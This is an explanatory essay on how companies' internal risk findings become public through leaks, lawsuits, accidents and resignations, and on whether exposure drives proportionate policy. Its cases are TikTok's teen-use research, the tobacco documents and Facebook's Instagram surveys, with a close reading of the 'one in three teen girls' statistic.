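# Leaked internal safety documents and their effects on technology policy and public trust

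## How internal safety findings become public, and four views of what follows

Companies that sell risky products often study the risks themselves. An internal risk finding is a result, estimate or warning about a product's harms that is produced inside the company that makes it. Tobacco firms, opioid manufacturers, social media platforms and artificial intelligence developers have all held such findings. Many became public without the company's consent, because an employee passed papers to a reporter, a court unsealed documents or somebody made a clerical mistake. New laws and large settlements followed some of these exposures, while others had no visible result. People disagree about whether exposure tends to produce sensible policy, cause needless alarm, make companies more secretive or have little effect.

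A case against the video app TikTok shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Fourteen state attorneys general investigated the company for more than two years, and in October 2024 a group of states sued it, alleging that it had designed the app to addict young people and had deceived the public about the risks. The states had signed confidentiality agreements with TikTok, so they blacked out the parts of their complaints that drew on its internal papers. Kentucky redacted its complaint badly, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok had determined that a viewer forms a habit after 260 videos. It also reports that when TikTok tested a tool that prompts teenagers after an hour of use, their average daily viewing fell only from about 108.5 minutes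 to 107. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the request of Kentucky's attorney general. TikTok's spokesman said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

Sixteen months later, a judge let Kentucky's suit against TikTok go forward without ruling on its merits, according to WKMS's *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward* (2026). In September 2026 TikTok settled a separate suit that Alabama had brought in 2025, agreeing to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state and a ban on their use of the app between midnight and 6 a.m. (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). The release of the 30 pages may not have led to this settlement, even though Alabama sued after they came out. Kentucky and other states had obtained TikTok's internal papers through their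 own investigation and had already sued before any reporter read the hidden text, so Alabama might have sued without the release.

### Five routes into the open

A leak is the release of internal material by an insider, or someone close to one, without the company's permission. Leakers usually go to the press. David Egilman, a physician and expert witness in a lawsuit over Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave company records from the case to the *New York Times*. According to *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (2019), given to a committee of the US Congress, Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and Egilman agreed in 2007 to pay the company $100,000.

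An employee can instead make a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. The report normally goes to a regulator, and the public may hear of it much later or never.

Lawsuits are another route, with more steps. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, but this does not make them public. The parties usually exchange documents under a protective order, which a US federal judge may grant for "good cause". Such orders often give companies wide latitude to mark emails, data and research as confidential, according to Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators*. A document enters the court record only when one side files it to support an argument. The law then presumes that anyone may read it, and in most federal circuits a party that wants it sealed must show a compelling reason. A court unseals a document when it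 decides to make public something it had kept secret.

Judges rarely hold parties to that standard. In *Sealing Order Reform*, Engstrom, Engstrom and Gelbach (2026) analysed more than 2 million federal cases and found that judges granted about 90% of motions to seal. About three quarters of the motions were unopposed. The team read more than 600 sealing orders in detail, and roughly half cited no legal standard. Reuters had earlier examined 115 of the largest product liability cases of the previous 20 years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in 55 of them (Claims Journal, 2019), and Levine and Girion reported that judges gave no explanation in 85% of those cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers seldom object, because a fight over secrecy prolongs the case and costs their clients money.

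Documents can also become public without anyone deciding to release them, as happened with Kentucky's faulty redactions. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, because its website software made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) broke the story in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, and the company blamed human error. One of the files was a draft blog post about an upcoming model that, according to Fortune (2026), presented unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make such exposed files much easier to find.

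The remaining route is a public resignation, a departure in which the employee states a safety concern openly, with or without documents.

### What each route leaves out

Litigation yields by far the most material. Lawsuits against tobacco companies released more than 47 million pages, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* reports that an archive of opioid industry papers held more than 3 million documents by April 2023. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 health studies based on internal company documents, and 350 of them used papers from litigation. One relied on a whistleblower's documents, which later also came out in court. Leaks matter more in some fields. Dong and Gagnon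 (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, reviewed 18 studies of chemical companies, of which 15 used litigation papers and seven used leaked memos.

Even 47 million pages are an incomplete record and may not represent everything a company wrote. Tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* notes that they also withheld some key papers by claiming trade secrets or legal privilege. (Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of court, unless the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud.) Still, a litigation archive lets a reader follow a finding from the first draft to the executive's reply. A leaker typically supplies only a selection, and the reader cannot tell what the leaker left out.

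Court papers can also leave out context, because an opponent chooses the quotations. The most repeated claim from the Kentucky complaint was that an average user is likely to become addicted to TikTok in under 35 minutes. TikTok's research found only that users form a habit after 260 videos. The state's investigators noted that a video can be as short as 8 seconds, so 260 videos could take a little under 35 minutes. The claim therefore assumes that every video is that short and that a habit is the same as an addiction. Readers of the complaint can't judge how far this inference holds without the original study.

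Documents exposed by accident haven't been selected by an interested party, but they are often unfinished. Anthropic described its exposed files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication, and many were unused images, banners and logos. A draft shows what somebody wrote at one moment, which may not be the company's settled view.

### Who has legal protection

American law protects corporate employees least when they take internal findings to the press, the fastest route to the public. In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who had complained to managers about the company's auditing practices and then given internal emails to a Seattle newspaper. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011) because the provision they relied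 on covers reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress and supervisors, but not the press. Government employees have more protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless the information is legally secret, and courts have applied it to people who went to reporters.

The Boeing ruling also shows a gap in Sarbanes-Oxley. The law concerns fraud, so an employee who knows that a product is dangerous, but not that anyone has lied to shareholders about it, may have no claim. Similarly, a policy analyst interviewed in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that laws protecting reports of illegal conduct may not cover a warning about a catastrophic AI risk that no statute yet forbids. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, was the first US state law with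 whistleblower protection specific to AI. The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law.

These rules affect what the public sees. *Transformer*'s writer, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports from experience that most approach the media only after raising the matter informally and then trying an official channel. So by the time a leak appears, the company has often known about the concern for a while, and the source also has a grievance.

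### Why a resignation without documents is weaker evidence

An internal memo is usually written before the public dispute begins, and it has a date, an author and a recipient who could have objected to it. Outside experts can check its numbers, and a court can demand the data behind them. By contrast, a former employee who resigns in protest speaks afterwards and from memory, sometimes in general terms because a contract forbids the details, and may know one team's work well but little about the rest of the company.

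Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere but much poorer evidence that the person is right, because two honest employees can read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. An outsider who never sees the results has no way to choose between them. Regulators and litigants can, however, learn from a resignation which records to ask for.

The silence of colleagues who stay, or who leave quietly, should not be treated as strong evidence either. In July 2024 insiders complained that non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such reports and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Where such contracts exist, a low number of public complaints may mean that there are few problems, or only that people are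 being careful about what they say.

### Four views of what follows

On one view, exposure lets lawmakers and regulators act on evidence instead of suspicion, because a company may know of a harm years before they do. Girion testified that each of several investigations she had based on sealed court records prompted legislation, government inquiries or changes in corporate behaviour, though she was judging her own work.

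Critics reply that leaks cause more alarm than the evidence justifies, because a striking sentence spreads more widely than the study it came from. Dong and Gagnon quote the sociologist Ulrich Beck: "The social effect of risk definitions is not dependent on their scientific validity." They use the remark mainly to explain how companies hide real risks, but it applies equally to risks that the public overestimates.

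Another worry is that leaks may have a chilling effect, in which fear of exposure reduces research, record-keeping or candour. Managers who have seen a finding in the newspaper may commission fewer studies, write less down and invite fewer people to meetings. Matt Perault, formerly of Facebook's public policy team, predicted this in ProMarket after the employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's research in 2021. He disclosed that his university centre takes money from Facebook.

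The last view is that exposure changes little until courts or regulators act, because publicity fades and the company disputes the quotations. Only a body that can compel testimony, impose penalties or order changes can create serious consequences for ignoring the finding.

More than one of these views can be true of the same case. A leak might lead one state to pass an excessive law and also lead the company to keep less research on file.

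### When a response is proportionate

A policy response is proportionate if its scope and burdens match the size and certainty of the harm shown by all the evidence, including studies that the exposed papers omit. This standard helps distinguish a law that has caught up with a harm from one that has overshot. Applying it means asking how many people the product hurts, how badly, and how certain that harm is, as well as what the measure costs in money and what benefits and freedoms people lose. It also means asking whether the authorities corrected the measure when better evidence arrived.

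The size of a harm and its certainty have to be assessed separately. A one-in-ten chance that a product injures 10,000 people a year has the same expected number of injuries as the certainty that it injures 1,000. Yet the uncertain case favours cheap, reversible steps, such as a warning label or an independent study, while the certain one may justify an immediate recall.

Doing nothing can also fail the test. Documents that became public in 2014 showed that the gunmaker Remington had known since the late 1940s about a defective trigger in its Model 700 hunting rifle. Levine and Girion report that by 2014 nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the fault. Remington then recalled the rifles. The recall fitted the harm but came decades late.

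TikTok is a harder case. A huge number of people are exposed, since the company estimated that 95% of smartphone users under 17 open the app at least once a month. The evidence of harm is less certain. The company's research, as quoted in the complaint, found that compulsive use "correlates with" anxiety and other problems, but a correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Alabama's two-hour limit changes little for the typical teenager, because average use in TikTok's own test was already below two hours. It mainly restricts the heaviest users, who are also the ones the research gives most reason to worry about. The limit therefore looks defensible, provided the state checks whether it works.

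### The trouble with cause and effect

A leak caused a law only if, without the leak, the law would have come later, in a weaker form or never. Nobody can observe that alternative. In the TikTok case, financial incentives to settle are also a strong rival explanation. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, shows that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had settled with the states a month earlier for at least $12 billion and promised them $5 billion more if its competitors accepted similar commitments. TikTok's agreement repeats some of Meta's language. It also pays Alabama $116.2 million up front and a further $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Those incentives would have existed even if Kentucky had redacted its complaint properly.

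Timing also makes a leak's effect harder to isolate, because leaks tend to come when concern is already rising. Perault recalls that leaking at Facebook grew after the 2016 US election, as employees struggled with the company's role in spreading misinformation and reporters sought material from them. Lawsuits follow injuries, so discovery also comes after a harm has become visible. Public concern can therefore lead to both a leak and a law, and the law can follow the leak even if the leak did nothing to bring it about.

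Known leaks are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that drew attention. Suppose that companies suffer 100 exposures, that ten make national news, and that five of those ten precede a new law. Someone who studies only the famous ten will conclude that exposure leads to a new law half the time, when the true rate could be as low as one in twenty. Even a deliberate effort to list cases, such as the AI Whistleblowing Initiative's collection from AI companies, can include only those that somebody noticed. The bias can also run the other way, since studies of famous leaks miss cases in which a regulator quietly acts on a confidential report. Research on internal documents is also skewed toward one industry. Of the 361 studies that Wieland and colleagues found, 325 concerned tobacco, so lessons about "industry" often come from tobacco companies.

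The Remington comparison is more persuasive than most because judges had kept proof of the defect under seal in successive lawsuits since the early 1980s, and the recall came only after a judge refused to seal it. The defect had not changed in the meantime. But the documents emerged in a class action over the same rifles, so publicity and legal pressure arrived together. In any other case, it is similarly useful to find out what investigators already knew, which bills and lawsuits were already under way, and what happened in places or periods where the same finding stayed secret.

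## The view that leaks let the law catch up: the tobacco documents

Tobacco is the best case for this view, because cigarette makers' private writings about an enormous harm contradicted their public statements. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made the argument in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996). Brown & Williamson and its British parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), had known since at least the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive and that smoking probably caused cancer, but they kept their research from the public, the government and the courts. On this account, the law was late because the government and the courts lacked facts that the companies had, and exposing the documents supplied those facts. Lisa Bero, a science policy specialist who worked with Glantz, argued in *Implications of the tobacco industry documents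 for public health and policy* (2003) that the documents contain information unavailable elsewhere.

The industry's record in court before 1994 fits this account. Smokers had been suing since 1954 without collecting any money. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes how the defence changed, though it was written by lawyers who represented Minnesota against the industry. In the early cases the companies argued that nobody had shown that smoking caused cancer, and in a 1960 trial the jury apparently agreed. By the 1980s, with warnings on every packet, they argued that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them. Internal papers about cancer would have damaged the first defence, and internal papers about addiction would have damaged the second. In 1993 the law firm behind the most promising suits of the 1980s asked to withdraw from tobacco litigation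 after ten years, citing the cost.

### How the papers got out

Merrell Williams, a former drama teacher, took a $9-an-hour job in 1988 as a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that defended Brown & Williamson. The firm had him read company records and mark the sensitive ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013), he carried papers out under his shirt and in the lining of his overcoat. He had thousands of pages by the time the firm laid him off in 1992.

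Williams tried without success to interest a reporter, a federal prosecutor and an anti-smoking group, and then used the papers in his own claim. He had smoked the company's Kools for decades, and after he had heart surgery in 1993, a lawyer demanded $2.5 million on his behalf. Weiner (1996) reports in *The Cigarette Papers* that the two sides discussed a payment in exchange for secrecy, and that the company ended the talks, saying that tobacco companies never settle. A cheap settlement might have kept the papers secret. The company had meanwhile obtained a court order that stopped Williams from discussing them even with his own lawyer.

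Williams then found Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had made a fortune from asbestos cases. Scruggs and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, a congressman whose subcommittee had just questioned the heads of the big tobacco companies. All of them had sworn in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Scruggs also paid Williams $3,000 a month for more than a year and bought him a house and a sailboat, which later drew criticism. The *New York Times* ran its first story in early May. On 12 May Glantz's office received a box of 4,000 pages from a "Mr Butts", the name of a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

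Glantz moved the box to the university library because, he told Weiner, his office was too crowded. Brown & Williamson learned where it was in January 1995, sent investigators to watch the reading room, and sued to get the papers back, which also confirmed that they were genuine. Its property claim was weak because Williams had taken copies, so nothing was missing from the company's files. The company really wanted an order to stop the library from spreading the information, but American courts very rarely forbid publication in advance. The library was by then preparing to publish the papers on CD-ROM and the Web. The company lost in a San Francisco court, and on 29 June 1995 the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal.

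Three weeks later, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) gave almost a whole issue to five papers about the documents, written by Glantz, Bero and three colleagues. Eight reviewers had read the papers instead of the usual three. More than two dozen publishers had turned down the team's book, some saying openly that they feared a lawsuit, before the University of California Press took it. A week after the JAMA issue appeared, a House of Representatives committee moved to cancel Glantz's research grant. Congress eventually backed down.

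### What the companies had written

The best-known papers come from both the leak and the later Minnesota lawsuit. The table sets them out by date.

| Date | Writer | Content | Where it surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, scientist at R.J. Reynolds | Clinical data tend to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer | Minnesota case |
| 1958 | Three British scientists who had visited US tobacco companies | With one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer | Minnesota case |
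| 1963 | Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson | "Nicotine is addictive", and the company is in the business of selling it | Williams leak |
| 1965 | A Brown & Williamson scientist | Animal tests had shown tobacco smoke to be "weakly carcinogenic" | Williams leak |
| 1969 | William Dunn of Philip Morris | Cigarette smoke is of course a drug, but saying so in public could invite regulation | Minnesota case |
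| 1980 | An employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby | Companies can't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted | Minnesota case |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994), Yeaman thought nicotine was beneficial as well as addictive, and he advised the industry in his memo to acknowledge a possible link between smoking and cancer. He wrote that this might hurt the industry in court but would free the companies to work with health groups on finding and removing the harmful parts of smoke. The industry did not take his advice. In May 1994, Brown & Williamson disputed the press's reading of the leaked papers by releasing BAT studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive.

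In 1994, the leaked papers added little to what doctors knew about the dangers of cigarettes. Scientists had published serious evidence on smoking and lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The new information was about what the companies had known and when, which matters in law. A manufacturer that does not know its product is harmful may or may not owe damages, but one that knew of the harm and denied it may have committed fraud, and a jury can add punitive damages.

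In 1970 David Hardy, a longtime outside lawyer for the tobacco industry, warned Brown & Williamson about employees' statements suggesting that the company knew smoking was dangerous. He wrote that a plaintiff could use them to prove the case and claim punitive damages, and that their psychological effect on judge and jury "would undoubtedly be devastating". In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer, and Glantz credits the leaked papers with a key role in the verdict.

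### The rule that failed and the suits that succeeded

The leak's most direct effect on policy was at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law defines drugs to include products intended to affect the body's functions, so the agency's power over cigarettes depended partly on what manufacturers intended. Outsiders can seldom prove intent without internal papers. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), one of the five JAMA papers, concluded from 22 years of company records that Brown & Williamson and its parent intended nicotine to affect the body. Cummings and Pollay, in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, report that President Clinton later said the published summaries had influenced his decision to go ahead with regulation.

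The FDA issued its rule in August 1996, restricting the sale and promotion of cigarettes to minors. In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, holding that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco. More documents could not have supplied that authority, which had to come from a statute. Congress granted it only in 2009, 15 years after the leak, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

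Mississippi and Minnesota took another path in 1994, suing to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and the other states followed. The companies could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen to smoke, but they could not say this of a state, which could also afford a long lawsuit.

Minnesota's lawyers focused mostly on documents. The companies first offered only what they had already produced in earlier cases. When the state asked for more, their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". The state learned that the industry had indexed its own records during the 1980s, which cost R.J. Reynolds alone $90 million. Obtaining the indexes took 16 months and eight orders from the trial judge, but they showed the state's lawyers which papers existed and let them make more specific requests. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential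 Industry Documents*, recalls that many of the 35 million pages they received were junk, including thousands about tobacco beetles. The team copied 1 or 2% of the papers sent to the Minneapolis depository.

The companies fought hardest to withhold papers they said were protected by attorney-client privilege. The courts found that many contained science instead of legal advice, and that others fell under the exception for crime or fraud. The US Supreme Court declined to block their release, and the state received about 40,000 of them near the end of the trial. One, a Reynolds scientist's 1955 review of studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, had been in lawyers' files for four decades.

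The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it went to the jury. Minnesota was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and its co-plaintiff, the insurer Blue Cross, was to receive $469 million. The tobacco companies agreed to take down cigarette billboards in the state and to keep their documents open to the public in two depositories for ten years. MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008) reports that the companies blamed the settlement on a biased judge and on consumer laws tougher than those of many other states.

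In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth about $206 billion, with the major tobacco companies. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the companies promised yearly payments and gave up cartoons, billboards and branded merchandise. They also had to publish on their own websites the internal documents they had produced for the lawsuits. A critic in The Christian Century objected that the deal stopped states from suing again for the costs it covered and left the companies free of FDA regulation. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* notes that the states severely underfunded tobacco prevention despite receiving more than $27 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes.

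The federal government also sued the tobacco companies under the racketeering law known as RICO. A Philip Morris lawyer conceded in 2004 that the documents might reveal mistakes but denied that they showed "intentional fraud". In 2006 a federal judge found that the leading companies had misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking, and the case extended their duty to publish litigation documents until 2021. Congress cited this judgment among its reasons for passing the 2009 law. The documents can be traced from discovery to a court's findings and then to a statute, which is better evidence of their influence on the law than the order of events alone.

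There is weaker evidence that the documents helped bring about the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the treaty that member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2003. One article requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and the documents contain many examples of the interference it was meant to prevent. WHO's *Tobacco Industry Documents* credits the disclosures with advancing tobacco control around the world but does not test the claim. Even without the documents, countries might well have agreed on a treaty because of the number of deaths from tobacco.

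UCSF built a permanent online archive of the tobacco documents in 2002. By 2008, it held 43 million pages, and nearly 500 research papers had cited industry documents. Researchers have used the tobacco documents to study how lawyers steered scientific work, how companies disposed of records, and how the industry marketed and lobbied in dozens of countries. The university later added an opioid collection.

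### Did the documents reduce smoking?

The best-studied use of the documents is "truth", an advertising campaign for teenagers. Florida ran the first version from 1998. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, which the Master Settlement Agreement had created and funded, launched a national one. The ads drew on the industry's documents. According to Newswise's *Youth smoking prevention campaign increases accuracy of teens peer smoking perceptions*, they gave teenagers facts about tobacco and how companies marketed it instead of telling them not to smoke.

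*Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between truth Antismoking Ads and Youth* is the main evaluation of the campaign. It uses a national survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 each spring from 1997 to 2002. Because there was no randomised control group, it compares smoking trends among students in places where the ads ran more with trends where they ran less. The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The study attributes about 22% of that fall to the campaign, equivalent to about 16 fewer smokers in a school of 1,000 students.

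That is a large effect for advertising, but other causes account for more than three quarters of the decline. Youth smoking had been falling since the mid-1990s, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids acknowledges, although it fell faster after the launch. Cigarettes also became more expensive after the settlement, and young smokers are especially sensitive to price. The estimate could be too high if something else discouraged smoking more in the places with heavy advertising. The evaluators also weren't fully independent. Cheryl Healton, the president of the foundation that ran the ads, is the first author of a conference paper from the same research, *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between youth smoking*.

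Studies that followed the same young people over time have mostly supported the "truth" campaign, at least in the short run. *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) looked at who took up smoking, because much of the earlier evidence on such campaigns came from surveys at a single point in time. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites an estimate that "truth" kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years. But *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* reports no link between the ads and smoking among young adults one and two years later. It suggests that the effect may fade, or that ads made for schoolchildren work less well on people of 19 or 20.

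Florida gives a rough idea of what happens when antitobacco ads stop. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign in Florida* reports that youth smoking fell by 31.3% between 1998 and the end of the campaign in 2001. Over the next three years the rate fell by a further 14.6%. The slowdown is consistent with the ads having reduced smoking, but the continued decline shows that something else was reducing it too.

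None of these studies isolates the effect of the documents. A campaign with the same budget and no internal papers might have done nearly as well. The closest test is a comparison with "Think. Don't Smoke", a Philip Morris campaign in which young role models gave their reasons for not smoking. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* reports that exposure to "truth" was associated with stronger antismoking beliefs among both high-risk and low-risk youth, while exposure to the Philip Morris ads was not associated with stronger beliefs in the high-risk group. This suggests that ads about the industry's conduct work better. But a cigarette company had little reason to make its campaign effective, so the difference may be due more to the sponsor than to the documents.

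### What the leak added and what the courts added

Frontline's *Smoking Gun* (2008) makes the strongest claim for Williams, that none of what followed would have happened without him. Moore also gives the leak much of the credit, while Minnesota's lawyers emphasise discovery. All of these judgments except Frontline's come from people describing their own part in the events.

The courts brought out far more pages than the leak did. The leak amounted to about 4,000 pages, or roughly one for every 9,000 that the companies produced in Minnesota. Brown & Williamson had handed over 1,350 pages in all its earlier cases and gave Minnesota more than 4 million. But page counts understate the leak's value, because Williams's job was to find the papers that could hurt the company, so the leaked pages were in effect a selection of damaging ones.

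The courts' larger contribution was to obtain documents from more companies. Williams had papers from one corporate family, and in 1994 a sceptic could fairly have said that a single lawyer's opinion from 1963 proved little about an industry. Philip Morris, which had no comparable leak, had produced about 140,000 pages in earlier litigation and gave Minnesota more than 6 million. The 1958 report on the British scientists' visit then showed that belief in the cancer link was common across American companies. Because these documents came through discovery, they were not open to the usual objection that a leaker had chosen them. Japan Tobacco, by contrast, was not a party to the Master Settlement Agreement and has faced few lawsuits, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* describes it as having no transparency about its activities.

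It is less clear whether the leak helped discovery or nearly cut it short. In 1992 a legal scholar thought new lawsuits were unlikely to unearth strong evidence of a cover-up, and the leak proved him wrong within two years. Cummings and Pollay write that the published reports made later discovery easier. But Walburn remembers many lawyers saying in 1994 that the leaked papers made further discovery unnecessary. If Minnesota had listened to them, most of the archive might never have become public.

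The Yeaman memo offers limited evidence of what would have happened without Williams's leak. Ciresi and colleagues cite it by its number in the files that Brown & Williamson produced, so Minnesota would probably have obtained it anyway. The company might have tried harder to withhold a memo by its own general counsel if newspapers had not already printed it. Even so, the most likely effect of having no leak would have been a delay of a few years, at least for documents that Minnesota was determined to find.

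A delay would have mattered most at the FDA. Clinton backed regulation in the summer of 1995, when Minnesota was still fighting over document indexes, so the papers that influenced him came mainly from the leak. The leak probably strengthened a campaign that was already under way. Before the leak, the FDA's head, David Kessler, had told Congress in March 1994 that companies might be controlling nicotine levels, and Waxman had put the executives under oath. The payments, advertising limits and archive that came out of the state lawsuits outlasted the FDA rule that the leak helped to produce.

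Lawmakers responding to the tobacco documents also had an advantage that may be missing after other leaks. Before Yeaman's memo leaked, decades of published research had established how many people died from smoking, so lawmakers did not need the documents to judge the size of the harm. If they made a mistake, it was acting too late, and a striking quotation could hardly exaggerate the danger of cigarettes.

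## The view that leaks cause alarm beyond the evidence: Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers

Congress had no comparable body of evidence when it read Facebook's research on Instagram in 2021. Scientists disagreed about whether social media harmed teenagers, and the leaked studies were mostly opinion surveys and interviews the company had done to improve the app. Many people still took them as proof that Facebook, now Meta, was knowingly harming girls. Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Teens, Social Media, and Mental Health* says that, with some exceptions, people treated the leak "like a smoking gun".

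### What Haugen released

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who had worked on its civic integrity team and later in counter-espionage. She copied thousands of internal documents and disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Congress received redacted copies. The *Wall Street Journal* used some of the documents in September 2021 for a series called the Facebook Files.

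The *Journal*'s article on Instagram and teenage girls appeared on 14 September. A copy in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) quotes a 2020 Facebook study: "Social comparison is worse on Instagram." The study attributed this to Instagram's focus on the body and lifestyle, whereas TikTok centres on performance and Snapchat on the face.

In Facebook's first reply, *Using research to improve your experience*, Newton (2021) complained that the story focused on a limited set of findings but added that "we stand by this research". The company's tone hardened within two weeks, when its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), denied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the studies showed Instagram to be "toxic" for teenage girls. On 29 September Facebook published two of the slide decks with a critical note beside almost every slide. It had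 already paused work on a version of Instagram for children, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*.

Haugen gave a television interview to *60 Minutes* and then testified to a Senate subcommittee for more than three hours on 5 October. According to Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies*, she told senators little that the interview or the *Journal* had not already covered. Senators repeatedly compared Facebook to the tobacco industry, and Richard Blumenthal, who led the hearing, called the research "the definition of a bombshell".

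Teenagers were only one subject of the leak. WHYY's *The Facebook Papers* describes employees' anger at the company after the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and a system called XCheck that gave celebrities and politicians special treatment under the content rules. Other leaked documents showed how badly Facebook moderated posts in Arabic and in countries with violent conflicts. None of this evidence depends on who answered a survey, so the charge of exaggeration applies mainly to the research on teenagers.

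### How Facebook arrived at one in three

The most famous sentence in the leak was the title of a slide from November 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from a survey of 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how the survey worked.

The researchers listed 22 difficult experiences, including family stress, sleep problems and dissatisfaction with one's body. They showed each user six of these, chosen at random, and asked whether the user had had each one in the past 30 days, in life generally and not just on Instagram. Users who answered yes at least once got further questions about one of the experiences they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact. Facebook then merged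 the five answers into three.

Very few people reached any given follow-up question. Across all six countries, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. Raychoudhury published the girls' answers for several of the problems. The "worse" figures for body image and suicidal thoughts are what remains after subtracting the other two answers from the total.

| Problem the girl had reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
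|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

On 11 of 12 problems, more girls said that Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Body image was the exception. The preceding slide in the deck, titled "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse", got far less attention.

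The sample was also too small for precise estimates. Even a random sample of 150 girls would leave a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points on the one-in-three figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. The gap between the girls who said "worse" and those who said "better" is 10.5 points, with a margin of about 12, so the two groups could be equally large in the wider population. The real uncertainty was greater, because the sample was not random and Facebook did not adjust for people who ignored the survey.

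### Changing the denominator

The figure covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, one in three of whom said Instagram had made it worse. To get the share of all girls, that figure has to be multiplied by the share who felt bad in the first place. If, hypothetically, 30% of teenage girls on Instagram had felt bad about their bodies in the past month, about 10% of all girls would say that Instagram had made it worse. If half had felt bad, the share would be about 16%, and it would reach one in three only if every girl had.

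Both denominators are legitimate. A health official needs the share of all girls to see how common the complaint is, while a designer needs the share of girls who are already struggling to see how the app affects them, which was the study's purpose. A one-in-three chance of feeling worse is a serious result for those girls.

However, the way the smaller group was selected could make Instagram look worse than it was. If the app had helped a girl so much that she no longer felt bad about her body, she answered no to the screening question and was left out of the calculation, while a girl whose troubles had started on Instagram was included.

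Facebook's researchers left the qualification out of the slide's title, in a presentation for colleagues who knew how the survey worked. The *Journal* said the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues", although Raychoudhury complained that this was not explicit enough. But according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), the claim that spread was that 30% of teenage girls felt Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

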